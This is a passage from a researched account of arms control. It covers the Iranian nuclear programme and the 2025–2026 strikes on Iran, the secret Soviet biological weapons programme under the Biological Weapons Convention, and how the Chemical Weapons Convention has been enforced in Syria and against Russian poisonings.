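In the spring of 2025 Iran and the United States held five rounds of talks on a new deal. They were due to meet again on 15 June, but Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. American intelligence agencies had assessed in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented no evidence that this had changed. He argued that Iran could build weapons within a year, or even within months.

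Israel destroyed a pilot enrichment plant and the power supply at Natanz, hit uranium-processing plants at Isfahan, and killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. Israel had no bombs that could destroy Fordow, where Iran was making most of its 60 percent uranium. On 22 June the United States dropped 12 of its largest conventional bombs on Fordow and also struck Natanz and Isfahan. Some of the enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan that even those bombs could not reach, so the Americans aimed at the entrances.

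Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early American military intelligence report put the delay at only a few months, and a later one at one to two years. Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan would take years, but Iran doesn't need all three to make a bomb. By a rough calculation, about 170 of its better centrifuges, less than one percent of the machines it had before the attack, could turn 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium into enough bomb-grade material for one weapon in about a month. Iran would then need several more months, perhaps a year, to build even a crude weapon.

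Nobody outside Iran knows whether it has such a set of machines. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In May 2025 Iran warned the agency that it would move nuclear material if attacked, and on 16 June it announced that it was taking "special measures" to protect the material. The uranium enriched to 60 percent is in canisters about the size of a scuba tank.

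The strikes removed more equipment than the deal did but left more uncertainty. From early 2016 to mid-2019 the deal kept Iran about a year away from bomb-grade material, and inspectors were there to confirm it. The strikes may have delayed Iran for longer than that, but outsiders have to estimate the delay from satellite pictures and intelligence.

### The war of 2026

Inspections stopped when the bombing started, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but UN sanctions came back into force later that month. In November the IAEA's board passed a resolution critical of Iran, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. By then Iranian officials were saying that Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

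On 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed Khamenei. Nuclear sites were not the main targets this time, though the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that made heavy water for reactors. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

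In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. According to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), American officials read journalists the terms, which required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

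There was still no final deal in early December. The two countries have continued to exchange strikes, and the United States is blockading Iran's ports (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)). In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three, with Russia and China voting against. Both can veto any new sanctions, so the council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Neither vetoed the council's first sanctions on Iran in 2006.

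### The uninspected plant at Isfahan

In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked Iran that day. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it survived, or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the tunnel network, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

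The same tunnels probably hold a large part of the 60 percent uranium. Grossi estimated in March that they held a little over 200 kilograms. Satellite images show regular vehicle traffic around an entrance, and the IAEA may fear that Iran is moving uranium towards the new plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). If the plant works and the uranium is beside it, Iran might be able to resume enrichment at a site that the largest American bombs can't destroy. But American intelligence officials said in March that they were watching the site and would probably detect any attempt to move the material.

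In the last quarter, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, which the attacks left undamaged. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that nothing technical prevents inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. Iran told IAEA members in a statement on 18 November that it has no guarantee that the attackers would not use inspectors' findings for further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Soviet leaders had a similar reason to distrust the Baruch Plan in 1946.

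Iran's argument is partly self-serving. Iran had obstructed inspectors for years before anyone bombed Natanz, and the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared nuclear material. Yet inspectors, who have not returned to Natanz or Fordow since the attack, were visiting both sites regularly until then and would have noticed if Iran had begun to make bomb-grade uranium there.

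Any new deal with Iran would need the Additional Protocol, because the ordinary rules give inspectors little means of finding hidden sites. An American nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia could make Iran's acceptance harder to obtain, because it doesn't require the Saudis to accept the protocol. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) warns that Iran has always refused to be singled out for restrictions. The Saudi agreement could take effect in the second week of December 2026 unless Congress blocks it. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said his country would build a bomb if Iran did.

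### Whether fear of attack kept Iran from a bomb

Iran spent more than 20 years close to a weapon without building one. Fear of attack is a plausible reason, and there is some evidence that Iran paid attention to specific threats. In September 2012 Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN and said that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for one weapon. Over the next year Iran converted part of its stock into a form less convenient to enrich further, and stayed below that limit.

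Iran may have had other reasons not to build a bomb. Khamenei had declared nuclear weapons forbidden by Islam, though outsiders disagree about how binding this was. Openly moving to a bomb would have ended any hope of sanctions relief and might have pushed Saudi Arabia to follow. Iran's leaders may also have thought that being able to build a bomb quickly would give them most of the benefit of having one.

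If the threat of attack restrained Iran, it did so only at the last step, building a weapon. After 2019 Iran crossed every earlier line, including enriching uranium to 60 percent, and its nuclear plants suffered no major attack until 2025. Iran went that far because the threat was much clearer about building a weapon than about approaching one.

In 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran, although their own public evidence did not show that it had decided to build a bomb. Rafsanjani's claim that mastering the fuel cycle would protect Iran was wrong. A threat deters only if the threatened state believes it will be spared if it complies, and the attack damaged that assurance by suggesting that Iran could expect bombing whether or not it built a bomb. In July 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, asked how it could know that Israel would not strike again during talks. Iran's enemies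 attacked during negotiations twice in nine months.

### Whether the strikes worked

The case for force is that the June 2025 strikes achieved what sanctions and talks had not. Iran lost its three known working enrichment plants and nearly 22,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Iran had "no identifiable route" to bomb-grade uranium at those sites. Eighteen months later, there is no public sign of a bomb. Israel has also shown that its spies can find secret work and its aircraft can reach it if Iran tries to rebuild. Trump told reporters on 4 November that striking was "the only answer" in the long term.

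Critics reply that the strikes left Iran with what it would most need for a weapon, its expertise and its uranium enriched to 60 percent, and gave it a stronger motive to use them. Dumbacher argues in *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* that air strikes alone cannot end a programme of this size and that they encourage governments to hide their work. After the war, a new leadership could follow North Korea's example and stay quiet until it is ready to test. Politicians in Tehran are debating whether to build a weapon and whether to leave the NPT. Some of this may be a bargaining tactic, since Iran has threatened to leave the treaty before.

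Iraq's response to Osirak supports the critics on motive, but Iran is in a different position. No foreign power attacked Saddam's new programme for ten years, and few outsiders knew it existed. Iran would have to build in secret while Israel and the United States watch closely and are willing to strike again. It is also much nearer to a bomb than Iraq was in 1981. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a possible place to rebuild. The complex may be deeper than Fordow.

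Repeated strikes, an approach Israelis call "mowing the grass", could make up for some of this. Each round needs good intelligence, bombs that can reach the target and voters who will tolerate the consequences. The war raised prices for Americans, and when the Republicans lost the midterm elections in November 2026, Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran and told Vance, who had been working on the negotiations, to concentrate on crime and corruption at home.

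So far, there is better evidence that the strikes delayed Iran than that they stopped it. They destroyed most of what Iran would need for a large arsenal, but perhaps not what it would need for one or two bombs. Their effect on Iran's intentions is harder to judge, because a decision to build a bomb would be secret and inspectors can no longer visit the places where they would be most likely to notice it.

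## The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons use living organisms, or the toxins they make, to harm people, animals or crops. Inspectors in Iran could at least measure how far the country had enriched its uranium, but no similar measurement distinguishes work on biological weapons from peaceful biology. The treaty that bans these weapons also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then ran what was by far the world's largest biological weapons programme.

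### Why the United States gave up its weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, and he extended the renunciation to toxins three months later. The American programme had reached fruition after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. Nixon ended it without asking other countries for anything in return. The army destroyed its stocks in front of journalists over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

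The main official reason for the American decision to give up biological weapons was that they were not much use. Their effects depend on the weather, take days to appear and may reach the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack of any kind. Some of Nixon's advisers worried that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The decision also helped Nixon politically, because the public was angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and about a 1968 accident in Utah, when nerve agent apparently killed thousands of sheep.

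In the earlier inequality, B was small for the United States, while its loss if others acquired the weapons could have been large. The United States had the strongest conventional and nuclear forces, so it had good reason to want biological weapons banned.

### What the treaty bans

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time until March 1971, and then settled the wording with the United States. The two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

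The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bars members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them.

Whether work breaks the treaty therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow dangerous bacteria to develop a vaccine, but it would break the treaty if it grew them for a weapon, even with the same staff and equipment. The quantity produced gives some indication of purpose, but a plant that makes vaccine in bulk can switch to making weapons agents.

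A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official copies and register new members. The United States could accept such weak enforcement because it had already decided to give up biological weapons.

### A biochemist and a general

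The Soviet programme began in 1928 and was doing poorly by the late 1960s. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, said it was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Instead, at the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion. The Soviet Union signed the treaty about four months later. Zilinskas dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the documents are still secret.

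Zilinskas gives most of the credit to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the party's ruling committee) and wanted money for genetic engineering. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win over the leadership.

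Yefim Smirnov, the general who had run the military's biological work since 1954, argued for the programme inside the General Staff. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry. The programme was more secret than even the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal, and so few officials had the clearance to know about it that hardly anyone could object.

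### Biopreparat

A top-secret decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly reported to a directorate of the General Staff. The Soviet Union had a large industry making medicines and other products from microbes, so a new body with laboratories and production plants did not look odd. Its sites included research institutes in Leningrad, at Obolensk near Moscow and at Koltsovo in Siberia, and a large production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

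The ministries of defence, agriculture and health had their own sites. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to start mass production if a major war seemed likely, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later put its staff at about 30,000. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for the book, estimates that as many as 65,000 people worked on the whole effort between 1928 and 1992. Neither figure separates weapons scientists from people who did ordinary civilian work or did not know the programme's purpose.

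### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. In March 1980 the United States said publicly it suspected an accident at a military biological site.

It could not prove this. The treaty gave it no right to visit the city, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Anthrax does occur in livestock, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade the American government to give up biological weapons.

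Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk with a research team in 1992. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. The team plotted where the victims had been in early April 1979 and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and was now Russia's president, acknowledged in May 1992 that the military was responsible.

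It took 13 years to establish how dozens of people died in a city of more than a million. Investigators with a right of access could probably have done it in weeks, because the most important evidence was where people had been.

### Two defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. This was in March according to Zilinskas, but in October according to Leitenberg and University of Maryland lecture slides (2013). Pasechnik described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. In March 1990 the United States and Britain asked the Soviet government to end it.

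American and British leaders and officials raised the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg has no doubt, based on Politburo documents, that Gorbachev knew about it. The documents also show that the leadership had been discussing the programme since November 1986, under the heading "Special Problems", and had considered destroying the stockpile while keeping everything else.

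The Western governments mostly kept the dispute private. They needed Gorbachev's help with German reunification and arms control, and a public row might have weakened him against Soviet hardliners. Pakistan had benefited from a similar conflict between policy goals in the 1980s.

British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts were obstructive, but the visitors saw enough to conclude that the work was offensive. They had a defector who could tell them what to look for, as the Americans did in Taiwan.

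After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States pressed Yeltsin into admitting in 1992 that the programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and to dismiss the officers who ran it, but they stayed in their jobs. In September Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain that promised access to its military biological sites. Alibek defected that autumn. Russian negotiators spent years arguing over the terms of access, and the talks ended in 1996 without Russia granting it.

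Western governments had more success when they offered money. American and European programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which gave outsiders access and satisfied them that the work was now legitimate. The three main military laboratories, unlike these sites, did not need foreign partners and remain closed to outsiders. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has again claimed that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

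### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The simplest explanation is that Soviet leaders did not expect to be caught. Zilinskas lists good prospects for secrecy among six factors behind the decision. The timing also fits, if Leitenberg's dates are right. By August 1971 the superpowers had submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention without on-site inspection, so when the Central Committee approved the expansion that winter, it knew that inspectors would not be coming.

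But a low risk of detection doesn't explain why anyone wanted the weapons, and detection did not end the programme. The outbreak at Sverdlovsk led to an accusation but no penalty, and the programme ran for more than two years after Pasechnik defected. Inspectors would have made detection more likely, but punishment also depended on what Western governments were prepared to risk in their relations with Moscow.

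Another explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. The American government gave them some reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the biological programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it had stopped by the middle of that year.

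Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme suggested that the false stories may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since deciding to cheat is different from deciding how much anthrax to make. Leitenberg also notes that the Central Committee papers never mention the American stories, but the papers he has date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about 1971.

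The Soviet security services told weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, and many probably believed this. Senior intelligence officers had better information, and Zilinskas thinks they must have known that the American programme had closed. Soviet intelligence never located the supposed secret work. When a Soviet delegation visited the former American sites in 1972, its leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. Suspicion of the Americans helped generals and scientists argue for funding, so it is hard to tell how sincere it was.

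The third explanation, institutional momentum, is weak for 1971 but strong for later years. The military had thought of closing the programme, and it took Ovchinnikov and Smirnov to revive it. By 1990, though, it had dozens of sites and powerful patrons in the military and the defence industry. Military officials routinely lied to Gorbachev about it, and he was losing control of the country. Yeltsin seems to have thought he could abolish it by decree.

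There is little evidence that Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were vital, and they had thousands of nuclear warheads. Leitenberg finds that the delivery systems could not have reached the United States, apart from Alaska, and that the likely targets were in Europe and China. Zilinskas is more inclined to believe that the General Staff saw a use for the weapons in an all-out war with the United States, but none of the scientists he interviewed had the clearance to know the plans. The Soviet case suggests that a government may break a ban even on a weapon it could do without, if breaking the ban has few consequences and influential people benefit.

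### Why most other states kept out

Biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared in the 1970s. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the Biological Weapons Convention's meetings for many years, gives the treaty a major part of the credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The treaty probably helped by making the weapons disreputable and giving governments a reason to turn down scientists like Ovchinnikov.

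But most governments gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. The drawbacks that put off the Americans applied to everyone, and a secret weapon is a poor deterrent because adversaries don't know to fear it. Countries with serious enemies and the money for a large programme generally preferred nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. The convention has nearly 190 members, and for most of them B was probably close to zero.

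Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until after the 1991 Gulf War, and it built biological weapons in the meantime. South Africa was a full member when its apartheid government ran a small secret biological weapons programme in the 1980s. Both governments felt surrounded by enemies and already had other secret projects.

Nobody can say with confidence how many states have abstained from developing biological weapons. Outsiders took 17 years to get a clear picture of Biopreparat, and a small programme would be much easier to hide.

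### The protocol of 2001 and the talks now

In 1995 members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to verify compliance with the convention. Under the draft, they would have declared their most relevant sites, accepted visits to them, and faced an investigation if another member had grounds for suspicion. A new organisation would have carried out the visits and investigations, much as one does for chemical weapons.

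The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. The George W. Bush administration argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American work on biological defence and drug companies' trade secrets. Supporters said the aim was to make cheating harder and riskier, and that no inspection system catches everything. The Biopreparat visits of 1991 give this argument some support, since a few days on site were revealing even though the hosts were uncooperative. But those visitors already knew where to go, whereas inspectors under the draft would have had to choose among thousands of ordinary laboratories.

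Verification did not formally return to the agenda until 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group, which decides by consensus, ended its December 2025 session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It ended another session without one in February 2026. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

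By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of the draft report formally or informally, including almost all of the section on compliance, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These agreements commit no one until delegates adopt the whole report. Delegates are still divided over transfers of biological materials and equipment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states want easier access for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale. An Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

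The group's last scheduled session is in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report is due at a conference of all members in 2027. The draft would set up one body to advise on new science and another to help members with peaceful biology. The part on verification mostly lists what future discussions might cover, so adopting it would not give the convention any inspectors.

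## The ban on chemical weapons

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the ban on chemical weapons has inspectors, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every chemical weapon that members had declared. People who think prohibition can work often cite this ban, while critics answer that states gave up a weapon they had little use for.

Gas killed or injured more than a million people in the First World War. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments promised not to use it in war, but they could still make and store it. Many also reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. Italy broke the promise in Ethiopia in the 1930s, as did Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s. In 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people.

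The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Its members may not develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the convention's inspections.

### How the convention handles dual use

Factories make many poisonous chemicals for ordinary reasons. Phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Like the biological treaty, the convention therefore defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention allows police to use tear gas on rioters, for example, but bans soldiers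 from using it as a method of warfare.

To help inspectors apply this test, the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with looser rules for chemicals that have more civilian uses.

| Schedule | Example | Civilian uses | Yearly output that a site must declare | Sales to non-members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | Over 100 grams in a research laboratory | Forbidden |
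| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Over 1 tonne | Forbidden since 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | Over 30 tonnes | Only with a guarantee of peaceful use |

Companies report to their governments, which send declarations to the OPCW. Members must also declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Fundamental Provisions*. Inspectors check the declarations on site, visiting about 240 civilian plants in a normal year.

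These checks work best against large-scale production. An army would need many tonnes of gas, and a factory making that much has to buy, store and ship materials that its records should account for. A laboratory could make enough nerve agent to kill several people without reaching any of the thresholds.

The limits on sales made it expensive to stay out of the convention. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the convention five days before it came into force.

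### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover only sites that a government has declared, a limitation that Iraq exploited in its nuclear programme in the 1980s. To deal with hidden sites, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But the accused government can take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site, and it may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

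No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A government that suspects another may not want to reveal its sources. It would also be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, which is quite possible after a delay of more than four days, and it may expect a demand to inspect its own secret sites in return. The procedure might still discourage some cheating, though probably less each year it goes unused.

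### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared chemical weapons. The United States and Russia owned more than nine-tenths of the total. The others were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and a country that asked the OPCW not to name it, widely understood to be South Korea. According to the OPCW (2023), inspectors verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. The United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the final deadline. Old nerve agents are slow to destroy safely, and people living near the depots had objected to incinerators.

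The total excludes any weapons that governments hid. Libya declared a stockpile of mustard gas in 2004 but hid several hundred munitions filled with it, which the new authorities reported after Gaddafi's fall. The convention has 193 members, but Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

### Why states gave the weapons up

One explanation for the ban is that gas had little military value to modern armies, so they lost little by giving it up. Masks and suits protect most soldiers who have them, and the wind can blow gas back at the side that released it. Gas is usually estimated to have killed about 90,000 of the roughly nine million soldiers who died in the First World War. More than half of the soldiers killed by gas were Russians, who were short of good masks. Gas has been more effective against people without protection, such as Ethiopian soldiers, Iranian infantry and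 Kurdish villagers. If low value explains the ban, we would expect well-armed states to give up gas readily, governments fighting poorly equipped enemies to be tempted to keep using it, and states without a better deterrent to stay out of the ban.

The political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), doubts that gas was really that useless. Many new weapons worked badly and shocked people at first, but the objections faded as armies improved them, whereas objections to gas hardened. Price attributes this partly to an accident of timing. In 1899, before any army had gas shells, several governments agreed at The Hague not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, so a rule against gas already existed when armies began using it in 1915. Avoiding gas later became a mark of civilised conduct. A moral taboo should lead states to hold back even when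 gas would help them, and to try to hide any use of it.

Evidence from the Second World War is mixed. American troops did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into Pacific islands, although Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas, which supports Price's argument. But in July 1944 Winston Churchill asked British military planners to study gas attacks on Germany and told them to ignore moral objections. They advised against the attacks because gas would not be decisive and Germany might retaliate against British cities.

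Another explanation is verification. If it is correct, governments should hold out for inspections, and any cheating should happen where inspectors can't see. The negotiations did speed up after 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections.

Chemical companies also supported the ban. They helped to design the inspections and allowed trial visits to their plants, partly because Western firms had embarrassed the industry by supplying Iraq and Libya. The convention has rules to protect their trade secrets, whereas concern about drug companies' secrets helped to defeat the proposed biological protocol in 2001. If industry support was decisive, inspections should be easiest to agree on where companies fear trade barriers more than inspections. This support helps to explain why governments accepted the inspections, but not why armies gave up their weapons.

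### Syria and the threat of strikes

Syria built up its chemical weapons from the 1970s, mainly in response to Israel's nuclear weapons, and stayed out of the convention. On 21 August 2013, during the country's civil war, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government estimated that they killed 1,429 people, though other counts were lower. President Barack Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, threatened air strikes.

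The threatened strikes were far from certain. The British parliament voted against taking part, and Congress looked likely to do the same. Russia then proposed that Syria hand over its weapons. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, Syria joined the convention in September under Russian and American pressure and to avoid the strikes. By June 2014 ships had taken away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors have verified the destruction of all of them and of the 27 production plants that Syria declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

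Few threats of force have persuaded a government to hand over weapons it already had. The American threat against Syria in 2013 may have worked because Assad could survive without chemical weapons. He had aircraft and artillery to use against lightly armed rebels. The deal also gave him some assurance, because the United States and Russia needed his government to carry out the removal.

Assad did not keep the agreement. In 2014 government helicopters began dropping chlorine, which is not on the schedules because it has so many civilian uses, including water treatment. In April 2020 an OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) called it the obvious conclusion that Syria had either hidden some of its sarin in 2013 or made more since. Sarin also killed about 90 people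 at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and UN and OPCW investigators found that it had most likely been made from an ingredient in Syria's original stockpile, which makes hiding more likely.

Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks during the war, about 90 percent of them after the attack on Ghouta. Most involved chlorine, and no other attack killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. Removing the declared stockpile probably saved many lives, even though Assad went on using chemical weapons.

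The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later it struck again, together with Britain and France, after a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma. Inspectors have confirmed no sarin attacks since the first strike, but chlorine attacks continued. The OPCW penalized Syria more slowly and mildly. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden. Syria completed none of the required steps, and in April 2021 OPCW members suspended its voting rights.

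### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

The OPCW had known since 2014 that Syria's declaration contained discrepancies. Its inspectors raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. They could not search freely until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government began to cooperate. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved.

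In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. The bombs included the type that Syrian aircraft had dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Sampson's *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). The rockets were the type used at Ghouta, as Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* notes. In June Syria declared another production plant, an ingredient for nerve agents and some empty munitions. Because they were empty, these munitions are better evidence that Assad's government hid munitions than that it kept a large usable stock.

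Syria has since begun to destroy what the inspectors found. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights in July. By mid-October the government had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). Some evidence is missing, including 75 undeclared cylinders that disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

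Inspectors detected signs of cheating about ten years before they could find the hidden weapons. No member state demanded a challenge inspection, and Assad's government might have obstructed one anyway. Russia protected Syria at the Security Council. In November 2017 it vetoed an extension of the investigation that had blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

### Russian poisonings and gas in Ukraine

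Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The following March, according to the British government, Russian military intelligence officers used Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal survived, but a local woman later died. The OPCW's members responded by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. That August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with an agent from the same group, which the OPCW confirmed in October (Meduza, *OPCW member countries urge Russia to disclose information on Navalny's poisoning*, 2020).

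Navalny survived that attack but died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from Navalny. They concluded that poison was highly likely the cause of death, according to the Swedish government's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (2026). Russia dismissed this as "absurd insinuations" and argued that epibatidine falls outside the convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The convention's schedules do not list the toxin, but the convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill.

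The British government said the poisoning showed that Russia had not destroyed all its chemical weapons, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. That may be true, but one murder is weak evidence for it, because a laboratory can make enough poison to kill one person without drawing on an old stockpile. The poisonings do suggest that Russia kept the skills to make such weapons, which inspectors cannot destroy.

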